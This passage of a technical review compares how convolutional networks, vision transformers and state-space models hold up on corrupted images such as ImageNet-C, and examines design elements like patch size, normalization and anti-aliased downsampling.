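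MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, gives another reason to doubt that attention explains transformers' robustness. In tests by Benz and colleagues, Mixer-B/16 and an ordinary ResNet-50 both had about 76% clean accuracy, but the Mixer classified 47.0% of corrupted images correctly and the ResNet 39.2%. However, the two models' training recipes also differed. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) responds directly to Bai and colleagues and identifies several useful elements of the transformer design besides attention.

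### Modern convolutional networks

ResNet dates from 2015, so even with a matched recipe these studies compare a new design with an old one. Pinto and colleagues compared the newer ConvNeXt with BiT, ViT and Swin, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They kept each network's standard recipe because they think a shared recipe can weaken one of the families. In their view, the 100-epoch training in Bai and colleagues' study made DeiT much weaker than it should be. They also criticize Morrison and colleagues for comparing transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks that were not.

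The transformers' lead disappeared on all four shifted test sets, which consist of new photographs, hard photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B on all four, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points higher. Among the larger versions, Swin-L led by 1.3 points on the hard photographs and ConvNeXt-L led by 0.1 to 1.2 points on the other sets. The older BiT networks were far behind. The best of them classified 30.8% of the hard photographs correctly, compared with 52.6% for ConvNeXt-B. Pinto and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-C, so their conclusion that there is "no clear winner" is only indirect evidence about corruptions.

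Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea that attention helps a network find more reliable features because it draws on the whole image at once. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to tell two classes apart. After fine-tuning, every network classified the pairs perfectly. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, when the researchers randomized the digits, but stayed above 95% when they randomized the photographs. The transformers, like the convolutional networks, had relied on the easy digit.

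Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, matched individual networks more closely. Their ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 have 89 and 87 million parameters, were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and both reach 85.5% clean accuracy. They also compared a pair trained with CLIP, a method that teaches an image network to match photographs with their captions. Without fine-tuning, these networks had clean accuracies of 66.3% and 67.0%. In both pairs, ConvNeXt and ViT were about equally robust on average over several ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-C, but they could still differ on ImageNet-C alone.

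The same study weakens another common explanation, that transformers are more robust because they recognize objects by shape and convolutional networks by texture. Vishniakov and colleagues tested the networks on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. ViT chose the shape more often than ConvNeXt in both pairs, yet it was no more robust on average. Morrison and colleagues found that networks that relied more on shape were generally more robust, but there were exceptions among the twenty they tested. Swin-Tiny chose the shape slightly less often than ResNet-50 (25.2% of decisions against 26.2%), but its error score was 15 points lower.

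*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet-C scores for ConvNeXt and Swin, where lower is better. The scores cover 19 corruption types and are relative to ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet, so they are not comparable with standard mCE.

| Size | ConvNeXt clean accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt score | Swin clean accuracy (%) | Swin score |
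|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.9 | 67.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| Small | 82.8 | 59.5 | 82.9 | 63.0 |
| Base | 83.8 | 56.9 | 83.1 | 65.0 |

ConvNeXt does better at every size. The small versions have almost the same clean accuracy, and the 3.5 gap between their scores corresponds to about two points of corruption accuracy. Malik and colleagues also tested plain ViTs. ViT-B had the best score of all, 42.3, but they think its ImageNet-21k pretraining may be the reason. Their ViT-T scored 153.7, which would mean about 50% more errors than ResNet-50 despite 75.4% clean accuracy. That is hard to believe, and it casts doubt on the other ViT scores too.

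The studies disagree mainly because they choose different networks to represent each family. Comparing ResNet with DeiT favours transformers, while comparing ConvNeXt with Swin favours convolutional networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ConvNeXt-B falls between transformers of similar clean accuracy. Under matched training, a ViT is still about three points better than a ResNet of equal clean accuracy, but transformers are not more robust than convolutional networks in general. The comparison also depends on pretraining data, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs clearly outperformed ResNets only with enough pretraining images.

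### Visual state-space models

State-space models are a third family, which researchers adapted from language processing. Such a model reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. For input $x_t$, hidden state $h_t$ and output $y_t$, it computes

$$h_t=\bar{A}\,h_{t-1}+\bar{B}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

where $\bar{A}$ controls how much of the old summary the model keeps, $\bar{B}$ how much of the new input it adds, and $C$ what it reads out. The cost grows in proportion to the number of image patches, not with its square as in a ViT. Mamba, the best-known version, computes $\bar{B}$ and $C$ from the input, so the model can decide which patches to remember. VMamba applies this to images by scanning the patches in four directions (from the top, bottom, left and right), and it reduces resolution in stages, as Swin does.

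*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) compares VMamba with transformers on ImageNet-C. Du and colleagues call their score mCE, but it is probably a plain error rate, as in Bai and colleagues' study, because DeiT-S gets 41.2 in their study and 42.8 in Bai's. On that assumption, the last column below gives each network's approximate effective robustness, calculated from Taori and colleagues' trend line.

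| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption score | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.2 | +7 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 36.7 | +7 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 45.9 | −1 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 41.0 | −1 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 40.2 | −1 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 40.0 | +2 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 35.5 | +4 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 35.7 | +4 |

VMamba's corruption error is five or six points lower than Swin's at each size, and clean accuracy explains little of this gap. DeiT, the plain ViT, is the most robust for its clean accuracy. DeiT and Swin, both transformers, differ by about eight points, more than twice the gap that Bai and colleagues found between DeiT and the larger ResNets. Du and colleagues did not test any convolutional networks.

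Malik and colleagues did, and they also tested MambaVision, which combines Mamba layers with attention.

| Size | VMamba clean accuracy (%) | VMamba score | MambaVision clean accuracy (%) | MambaVision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.3 | 65.1 | 82.1 | 66.6 |
| Small | 83.5 | 53.1 | 83.2 | 50.5 |
| Base | 83.8 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 49.6 |

VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B have the same clean accuracy, 83.8%, but VMamba-B's score is 3.1 lower (lower is better), equivalent to about two points of corruption accuracy. This lead is small, no larger than the differences between ordinary convolutional networks in Taori and colleagues' tests. MambaVision-B's score is seven lower than ConvNeXt-B's, with only 0.2 points more clean accuracy. In both studies, VMamba's robustness stops improving after the small version, so its advantage over other networks may not carry over to much larger models.

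## Design elements that lower corruption error

The eight-point gap in effective robustness between the transformers DeiT and Swin probably comes partly from differences in their components. Researchers measure a component's effect with an ablation, in which they add or remove the component, retrain the network with the same recipe, and compare the scores.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports the most detailed ablation on ImageNet-C. It adds parts of the transformer design to a ResNet-50, first one at a time and then together. It trains all the small networks with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and keeps their computation close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations per image. Its ImageNet-C scores are probably average error rates on corrupted images, since DeiT-S has the same score, 42.8, in Bai and colleagues' study. The approximate effective robustness figures below again come from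 Taori and colleagues' trend line.

### Depthwise convolution and inverted bottlenecks

An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and mixes channels in one step. With $C$ channels in and out, a $k\times k$ filter takes $k^2C^2$ multiplications per position. A depthwise convolution applies a separate filter to each channel, which takes only $k^2C$, and leaves the mixing to 1×1 convolutions. With 384 channels and 3×3 filters, the depthwise step takes 3,456 multiplications per position instead of 1.3 million. An inverted bottleneck expands the channels fourfold inside the block and then reduces them, the reverse of the order in ResNet-50.

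The team built four blocks. One is ResNet-50's bottleneck with a depthwise convolution. The other three are inverted bottlenecks that place the depthwise convolution between the expansion and the reduction, before both (as in ConvNeXt), or after both. The team used the saved computation to widen the layers.

ResNet-50 has 78.4% clean accuracy and misclassifies 51.2% of corrupted images. The four new networks have 79.6% to 80.0% clean accuracy and misclassify 47.7% to 50.1% of corrupted images. Based on the trend line, their higher clean accuracy should raise corruption accuracy by about three points, and the actual gains were between one and three and a half points. The new blocks improve the classifier but don't make it more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

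### Patch size

ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Together these layers use overlapping windows to reduce a 224×224 image to 56×56 positions. A ViT instead multiplies each non-overlapping patch by the same matrix, which is equivalent to a convolution whose filter is as wide as its step. The team put this patch layer into the four networks with patches of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They removed later reductions in resolution where necessary to keep the final feature map at 7×7, and added or removed blocks to keep the computation similar. The scores below are averages over the four blocks.

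| First layer | Clean accuracy (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's own | 79.8 | 48.7 | −1 |
| 4×4 patches | 79.9 | 49.4 | −2 |
| 8×8 patches | 79.8 | 46.4 | +2 |
| 16×16 patches | 78.1 | 43.6 | +8 |

The 8×8 patches lowered corruption error by 2.3 points with no change in clean accuracy, so this gain can be interpreted without adjusting for clean accuracy. The 16×16 patches lowered corruption error by 5.1 points even though clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, a drop that would normally reduce corruption accuracy by three or four points.

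The researchers don't explain why large patches help. One possible reason is averaging. A filter that averages 16 pixels shrinks independent pixel noise to a quarter, and one that averages 256 pixels shrinks it to a sixteenth. But a filter that detects fine detail does not average, and the researchers report no scores for individual corruption types, so it is unclear whether the gain is mainly on noise. Lowering the resolution is not enough by itself. The researchers also tried four consecutive 3×3 convolutions that each halve the resolution, which shrinks the image sixteenfold too. These networks had better clean accuracy than the ones with 16×16 patches, but their errors on corrupted images were between 46.2% and 49.0%, little better than with ResNet's own first layer.

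Patch size may also explain part of the difference between DeiT and Swin. DeiT uses 16×16 patches, while Swin and ConvNeXt start with 4×4 patches, the size that did not help here. In the same paper, ConvNeXt-T is about one point above the trend line and DeiT-S about five. Smaller patches may instead help against adversarial attacks, since Wang and colleagues cite a study in which they made ViTs more robust.

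### Kernel size

A 3×3 filter covers only the immediate neighbours of a position, whereas self-attention can relate any two patches. Larger filters provide some of that reach without attention. Enlarging the filters in an ordinary ResNet-50 from 3×3 to 5×5 would raise computation from 4.1 to 7.4 billion operations. With depthwise convolution, enlarging them to 13×13 typically adds only 0.3 billion operations, but it adds 1.4 billion if the block design applies the filters to the expanded channels.

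As filter size increased from 5×5 to 13×13, clean accuracy and robustness generally improved and then levelled off. Larger filters helped less in networks that already had 16×16 patches. Errors on corrupted images fell by 1.8 and 1.4 points in two of the networks and by 0.2 and 0.1 points in the other two. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so large filters add little effective robustness.

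Large filters can also make training unstable. This happened with 11×11 filters in one block, so the team used 7×7 there. They later added branches of small filters during training and merged them into the large filters afterwards, so the branches add no computation at test time. This fixed the instability and lowered one network's error from 41.6% to 38.1%, but the errors of the other three networks changed by only −1.2 to +0.5 points.

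### Fewer activation and normalization layers

An activation function makes a network non-linear. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A normalization layer rescales the values that pass through it. A ResNet block has an activation layer and a normalization layer after each of its three convolutions, and a transformer block has fewer of these layers. The team removed two of the three activation layers and then two of the three normalization layers.

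The best activation to keep was always the one after the convolution that expands the channels. Keeping a different one lowered one network's clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%. With the best choice, errors on corrupted images fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points in the three inverted bottlenecks and rose by 0.4 in the other block. Clean accuracy improved or worsened along with corruption error each time, and the trend line predicts changes of about this size.

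Removing normalization layers as well changed the errors by −2.3 to +0.6 points. The +0.6 is doubtful because two rows of scores for that block are identical to rows under another block, probably because of a copying error. At best, the step adds one or two points of effective robustness. It also made training up to 23% faster.

### The elements combined

The next table uses the block that places the depthwise convolution after the reduction, because the figures in the survey by Wang and colleagues come from that block.

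| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 0 |
| New block | 79.6 | 49.0 | −1 |
| + one activation layer | 80.7 | 46.6 | −1 |
| + one normalization layer | 80.5 | 46.4 | 0 |
| + 11×11 filters | 81.3 | 43.6 | +1 |
| New block with 16×16 patches only | 78.0 | 43.8 | +8 |
| 16×16 patches and 11×11 filters | 78.1 | 43.7 | +8 |
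| 16×16 patches and fewer layers | 79.7 | 40.7 | +7 |
| All of them | 79.9 | 41.6 | +6 |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | 79.8 | 42.8 | +5 |

Without patches, the other elements lower the error from 49.0% to 43.6%, but nearly all of that reduction comes with higher clean accuracy. The 16×16 patches provide the effective robustness but lower clean accuracy, which the reduced layers restore. The effects of the elements do not simply add up, since the network with all of them does slightly worse than the one without large filters. Repeated runs of the full networks varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the gain from patches is not due to chance, though differences of a point between combinations might be.

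Wang and colleagues list this work at 43.8% error on corrupted images and 22% on clean ones, and count it as one of the two best methods for a ResNet-50. That entry is for the network with patches only, which is not the work's best network. The comparison with other methods is also uneven. The 2019 ResNet-50 gets about 61% of corrupted images wrong, 17 points more than this network, and about ten of those points come from the training recipe, two from the new block and five from the patches.

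With all the elements, the four networks have corruption errors of 40.9% to 42.3%, slightly lower than DeiT-S, without using any attention. But ConvNeXt-T, which needs the same amount of computation, has a corruption error of 41.6% and a clean accuracy of 82.1%, more than two points higher than that of any of the four. ConvNeXt-T is therefore the better classifier to deploy, even though its effective robustness is lower. In the work considered here, only this team has measured these elements separately on ImageNet-C.

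### Normalization statistics under corruption

ResNets use batch normalization. During training, each such layer computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel over a batch of images, and keeps running averages of them. At test time it applies the stored values:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. The stored values describe clean images. Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog lowers its mean to 4 and its standard deviation to 0.8. The layer still subtracts 10 and divides by 2, so a typical value comes out as −3 instead of 0. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, a ReLU then turns almost the whole channel into zeros. Noise can cause the opposite problem by increasing the spread.

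A simple way to lower corruption error is to recompute the batch normalization statistics on the corrupted test images. Wang and colleagues list an mCE of 64.9 for a ResNet-50 with one such method, AdaBN, and 62.2 for CorrectBN, which uses statistics from both training and test data. The 2019 ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. (The survey lists 49.3% as CorrectBN's clean error, but this must be its error on corrupted images, since an mCE of 62.2 corresponds to about 49%.) These methods go beyond a change in architecture because they adapt the network to the test data. They also need a batch of similar images, since a single photograph does not give reliable statistics.

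Instance normalization computes the mean and variance of each channel from the image itself instead of using stored values. The survey cites evidence that it makes networks robust to haze, fog and smoke. Layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, normalizes each patch vector by its own mean and variance, so it also has no stored statistics that could fail to match corrupted images.

### PreLayerNorm

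A ViT can still react badly to a change in contrast, because of its positional embedding. This is a learned vector that the network adds to each patch vector to mark where the patch was. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, compare two ways of doing this. With patch vectors $X$, positional embedding $E$ and layer normalization $\mathrm{LN}$, ViT and Swin compute

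$$z_{\mathrm{ViT}}=\mathrm{LN}(X+E),\qquad z_{\mathrm{Swin}}=\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{LN}(X)+E)$$

Higher contrast makes the patch vector $X$ larger but leaves the positional vector $E$ unchanged. If $X$ has length 4 and $E$ has length 2, the position makes up a third of the combined length. Tripling the contrast reduces that to a seventh, which weakens the network's information about where each patch belongs. Swin's extra normalization, which the paper calls PreLayerNorm, brings $X$ back to a fixed scale before $E$ is added.

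Kim and colleagues fine-tuned four convolutional networks, a ViT-L and a Swin-L on photographs of cars and dog breeds, using the same training settings. ViT-L matched or beat the convolutional networks on most changes to the images, including rotation and blur. It was slightly weaker on brightness and lost far more accuracy when the researchers raised the contrast. Swin-L did not have this problem with contrast. Neither did a hybrid that replaces the patch layer of a ViT with the early layers of a ResNet, which suggests the patch layer is the cause. After the team added PreLayerNorm to ViT and fine-tuned it, ViT was about as robust to contrast as the other networks.

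The theory is less exact than the paper suggests. The proof treats a change in the image as $aX+b$, with the same number $b$ added to every entry of the vector. Brightening an image actually adds a different amount to each entry, because each entry comes from a different filter. Layer normalization therefore cancels a rescaling of $X$ but not every shift. The training recipe also affects robustness. A fine-tuned DeiT, which has ViT's architecture but was pretrained with stronger augmentation, was more robust to contrast changes than ViT.

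Kim and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-C, whose contrast corruption lowers contrast. This would make the positional embedding too strong instead of too weak. The problem may still carry over, because contrast was the exception to ViT's lead over BiT in Paul and Chen's tests.

### Self-attention as a low-pass filter

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, describe self-attention as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation, and convolution as a high-pass filter. The reason lies in the weights. Before the final projections, attention gives patch $i$ the output

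$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from patch $j$. This is a weighted average, and averages smooth. If four patches have the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and equal weights, every output is 0, while four patches with the value 1 keep it. A convolution can have negative weights. The filter (−1, 2, −1) turns a constant row into zeros and multiplies the alternating row by four.

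*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) derives the same property mathematically and treats it as a weakness. Multiple attention heads, feed-forward layers and shortcuts can slow the loss of high frequencies, but they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor, so high frequencies still make up a shrinking share of the signal as a ViT gets deeper.

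The same smoothing could help with corrupted images, because pixel noise disturbs each patch independently and averaging over similar patches should cancel part of it. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) confirms Benz and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies than ViTs do. This fits the smoothing explanation, but both studies tested whole networks and did not isolate attention. The best evidence against attention as the main cause is that the networks with 16×16 patches match DeiT-S on corrupted images without using any attention.

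Park and Kim also report that attention improves generalization by flattening the loss landscape, meaning that the loss changes less when the model's weights change. They attribute this mainly to "data specificity" and not to attention's long reach, which would fit the small benefit of larger filters. Data specificity means that attention computes its weights from the image, whereas a convolution applies the same filter to every image. Their network, AlterNet, replaces the convolutions at the end of each stage with attention, and they report that it beats convolutional networks. *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties* (2022) adds uncertainty estimates to one of their accuracy plots and finds that the gains may not be statistically significant.

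### Robust Vision Transformer and Fully Attentional Networks

To make the transformer more robust, Mao and colleagues studied its components one by one. According to Wang and colleagues, Mao's group found that the CLS token and attention restricted to local patches both make a network less robust. Mao's group then built the Robust Vision Transformer from the components that helped, including its patch and position embeddings. The result on local attention may also explain why Swin ranks below DeiT, since Swin applies attention only inside small windows, but the available comparisons do not separate this effect from that of patch size.

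Zhou and colleagues added channel attention in their Fully Attentional Networks. Ordinary self-attention compares patches, whereas channel attention compares and reweights channels, the individual features that make up each patch vector. Channels that respond to the same object can then reinforce each other. Wang and colleagues report that this improves the grouping of image regions in the middle layers. They do not give the scores needed to tell whether either design helps at equal clean accuracy, and they describe the published findings on attention and robustness as inconsistent.

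### Suppress and Diversify

A method from 2026 changes how a network's first filters develop and leaves the architecture as it is. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measure how far a corruption $h$ moves the output $z$ of one channel, relative to how far it moves the image $x$:

$$D=\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}$$

A channel with a small $D$ is robust. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust channels shrank from the early layers to the late ones. A network that kept only the more robust half of the first layer's channels, with a new linear layer trained on top, lost less accuracy under corruption than one that kept only the other half.

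After each of the first five training epochs, the method compares the first layer's output on clean images with its output on copies that have altered contrast and added noise, and saves the filters when the two match well. It then keeps the most stable half of the saved filters and replaces the other half with copies of the stable ones, with their channels shuffled and their patterns flipped or transposed. The finished layer stays frozen for the rest of training, so it resembles the fixed first layers that other researchers have modelled on the visual system.

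| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ten other corruption types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, modern recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

The ordinary ResNet-50's corruption accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.7%. Its clean accuracy fell, for which the trend line predicts a drop of about two points in corruption accuracy, so effective robustness rose by nearly six points. But for the ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, pixelation and the three kinds of noise account for about 80% of the improvement in mCE, while snow, fog and brightness got worse by two to four points each. The trend line is also least reliable for noise. On the ten other corruption types, a ResNet-50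 improves by about one point or not at all.

Possible overlap between the noise in the selection images and ImageNet-C does not seem to be decisive. With a ResNet-18, low-frequency disturbances gave 34.8% corruption accuracy and contrast with noise gave 34.9%, compared with 32.9% for the ordinary network.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. They can recover most of the loss by using two networks and choosing one for each image based on the strength of the first layer's output. This requires storing a second network, and they report the pair's clean accuracy but not its corruption score. The random seed also matters more than they suggest. Eight runs with a ResNet-18 all had higher corruption accuracy than the ordinary network, but the results ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, a wider spread than the average gain of 2.5 points.

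They describe the method as independent of architecture, but it did not help transformers much. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the mCE of a small ViT fell from 76.2 to 76.1, and that of EfficientFormer, a transformer for mobile devices, rose from 73.7 to 74.4.

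## Anti-aliased downsampling

A ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times between a 224×224 image and its last 7×7 feature map. Each halving keeps every second value in each direction and discards the rest, which can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one that was never in the image. The usual remedy for this error, called aliasing, is to blur the signal before discarding values. Networks that do this make fewer errors on ImageNet-C, but most of the gain comes with better clean accuracy.

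### How a fine pattern turns into a coarse one

Take two waves along a row of eight positions. The coarse one repeats once over the row and the fine one three times.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse wave | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fine wave | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Keeping only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives 1, 0, −1, 0 for both waves, so no later layer can distinguish them. By the sampling theorem, a row needs at least two values per cycle to represent a wave, so four values can represent at most two cycles, and the fine wave has three.

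The filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. At position 0, with the row wrapping around at its ends, the coarse wave becomes (0.71 + 2 + 0.71)/4 = 0.85 and the fine wave becomes (−0.71 + 2 − 0.71)/4 = 0.15. After subsampling, the coarse row is 0.85, 0, −0.85, 0 and the fine row is 0.15, 0, −0.15, 0. The filter removes most of the false pattern and 15% of the real one. A wider filter, [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16, reduces the fine wave to 0.02 but also reduces the coarse one to 0.73.

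### BlurPool

Aliasing also makes a network sensitive to tiny shifts of the image. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. With windows of two values that move two positions at a time, the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

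Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the second discards every other value. Only the second step causes aliasing, so he blurs between the two. With the [1, 2, 1]/4 filter, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer. He calls the combination of blurring and subsampling BlurPool and uses it in three places:

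- Max-pooling takes the maximum at every position, and BlurPool then reduces the resolution.
- A strided convolution, which normally skips positions, computes its output at every position. The activation function follows, and then BlurPool.
- Average pooling is already a weak blur with the filter [1, 1]/2, so BlurPool replaces it with a stronger one.

The filters have no weights to learn, but the convolutions run at a higher resolution. Zhang left the first convolution of ResNet unchanged to save computation. In a small VGG network, the widest filter increased the running time by about 12%.

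He tested ResNet-50 with three filters, each applied both horizontally and vertically. Shift consistency is how often the network gives the same label to two shifted copies of an image. ImageNet-P, another test by Hendrycks and Dietterich, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip rate measures how often the network's label changes between frames.

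| Filter | Clean accuracy (%) | Shift consistency (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) | mCE | ImageNet-P flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 89.2 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 7.92 |
| [1, 1] | 76.8 | 90.0 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 7.71 |
| [1, 2, 1] | 76.8 | 90.9 | 58.4 | 73.7 | 7.05 |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 77.0 | 91.3 | 58.1 | 73.4 | 6.90 |

Even the weakest filter improved consistency by 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 points from doubling the depth to ResNet-101. The widest filter lowered the flip rate by 22% on sequences where the image moves sideways. It also helped with rotation, scaling and noise, and was slightly worse only on brightness.

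BlurPool's mCE is 73.4 when normalized by AlexNet, which would rank it second to last among the 18 methods with an mCE in Wang and colleagues' survey. The survey instead lists 58.1, which is Zhang's unnormalized error rate, and so ranks BlurPool just behind the two best methods for a ResNet-50.

Most of the improvement also follows from better clean accuracy. On the trend line from Taori and colleagues, the 0.9-point rise in clean accuracy predicts a gain of about 1.7 points in corruption accuracy. The actual gain was 2.4 points, which leaves about 0.7 points of effective robustness.

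The gains are largest on corruptions that add fine detail. Errors fell by 4.2 to 4.7 points on the three kinds of noise, by 4.4 on pixelation and by 3.5 on JPEG compression, and these five types account for almost 60% of the total gain. Errors barely changed on motion blur and elastic transformation. Averaging explains the result on noise, because applying the [1, 2, 1]/4 filter in both directions cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to three eighths of its original value.

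### Adaptive filters and cuts in the frequency domain

A single filter blurs a noisy background and the sharp outline of an object equally. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) therefore let the network predict a separate filter for each position and each of eight groups of channels. The filter weights are positive and add up to one, so each filter computes a weighted average. The network learns to blur more where the feature map has fine detail and less where it is already smooth.

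With 3×3 filters, fixed blurring raised a ResNet-101's clean accuracy from 77.7% to 78.4%, and adaptive blurring raised it to 79.0%. Consistency rose from 90.6% to 91.6% and 91.8%, respectively. With 5×5 filters, fixed blurring did not improve accuracy, while adaptive blurring still added 0.9 points, which suggests that the wider fixed blur removes useful detail. The adaptive module's extra parameters don't explain its gain, because a ResNet-18 with adaptive blurring reached 68.0%, while one with wider layers and even more parameters reached 67.7%. But the adaptive module made a ResNet-101 about 50% slower, and Zou and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet-C.

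The amount of blur can also vary with depth. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports that feature maps in deeper layers have a larger share of high-frequency energy, so it blurs them more strongly.

Grabinski and colleagues went further with FrequencyLowCut pooling, which converts a feature map into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes those that the smaller map cannot represent, and converts the rest back. In the example above, this would remove the fine wave completely and leave the coarse one intact. They designed it to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with quick adversarial attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. Cutting off frequencies sharply can leave ripples around edges, so *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) proposes a version that also removes these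 artifacts.

### Where the filters matter in a ResNet

Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, started from the fact that a convolution can learn to blur its input if its filter covers more than one position. ResNet-50's first convolution can do this with its 7×7 filters, but the shortcuts that reduce resolution cannot, because they are 1×1 convolutions that skip every second row and column. They discard three of every four positions without combining them with their neighbours.

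Vasconcelos and colleagues inserted a fixed three-value blur between the convolution and the activation function, in one place at a time. BlurPool blurs after the activation, which they think is too early because the fine detail an activation creates does no harm until the next reduction in resolution.

| Position of the blur | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.49 |
| Shortcuts that reduce resolution | 77.15 |
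| Convolutions that reduce resolution inside blocks | 76.88 |
| Max-pooling | 76.56 |
| First 7×7 convolution | 76.10 |
| Every convolution | 73.91 |

The shortcuts gained most, as predicted. Combining the three useful positions gave 77.47%.

The ImageNet-C results are harder to interpret because Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their mCE of 70.0 with 73.4 for BlurPool and 76.7 for the 2019 ResNet-50, but used different training code. Their own ResNet-50 without filters, which they trained for longer, scored 71.2.

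| ResNet-50 version | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in all three positions | 90 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| No filters | 180 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| RandAugment, no filters | 180 | 77.2 | 67.4 |
| RandAugment and filters in all three positions | 180 | 78.4 | 65.5 |

The first two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, and the gap of 1.2 in mCE corresponds to about 0.9 points of corruption accuracy. Frost accounts for over 40% of that difference. With filters in other combinations of positions, the 90-epoch network scored between 70.9 and 72.0, about the same as the network without filters.

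The networks with RandAugment were all trained the same way, and the researchers left out transformations that overlap with ImageNet-C. The filters raised corruption accuracy by about 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. On the trend line, a 1.2-point gain in clean accuracy corresponds to a gain of about 2.4 points in corruption accuracy, so the filters did not improve effective robustness. The general improvement in the classifier was enough to lower its mCE.

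### Vision transformers

A ViT reduces resolution only once, when it cuts the image into patches. Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* that this step and the attention between separate patches still cause aliasing. Their module smooths the output of attention before the network adds it to the shortcut. The module has eight fixed filters, mostly blurs, and a small layer that predicts how to combine them for each channel, followed by batch normalization.

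With this module in its early blocks, Swin-T's clean accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0% and its mCE fell from 60.7 to 59.8. The lower mCE corresponds to a gain of about 0.7 points in corruption accuracy, but the trend line predicts almost two points for a 0.8-point gain in clean accuracy. Batch normalization contributed about 0.3 of those 0.8 points, so the filters account for only part of the improvement.

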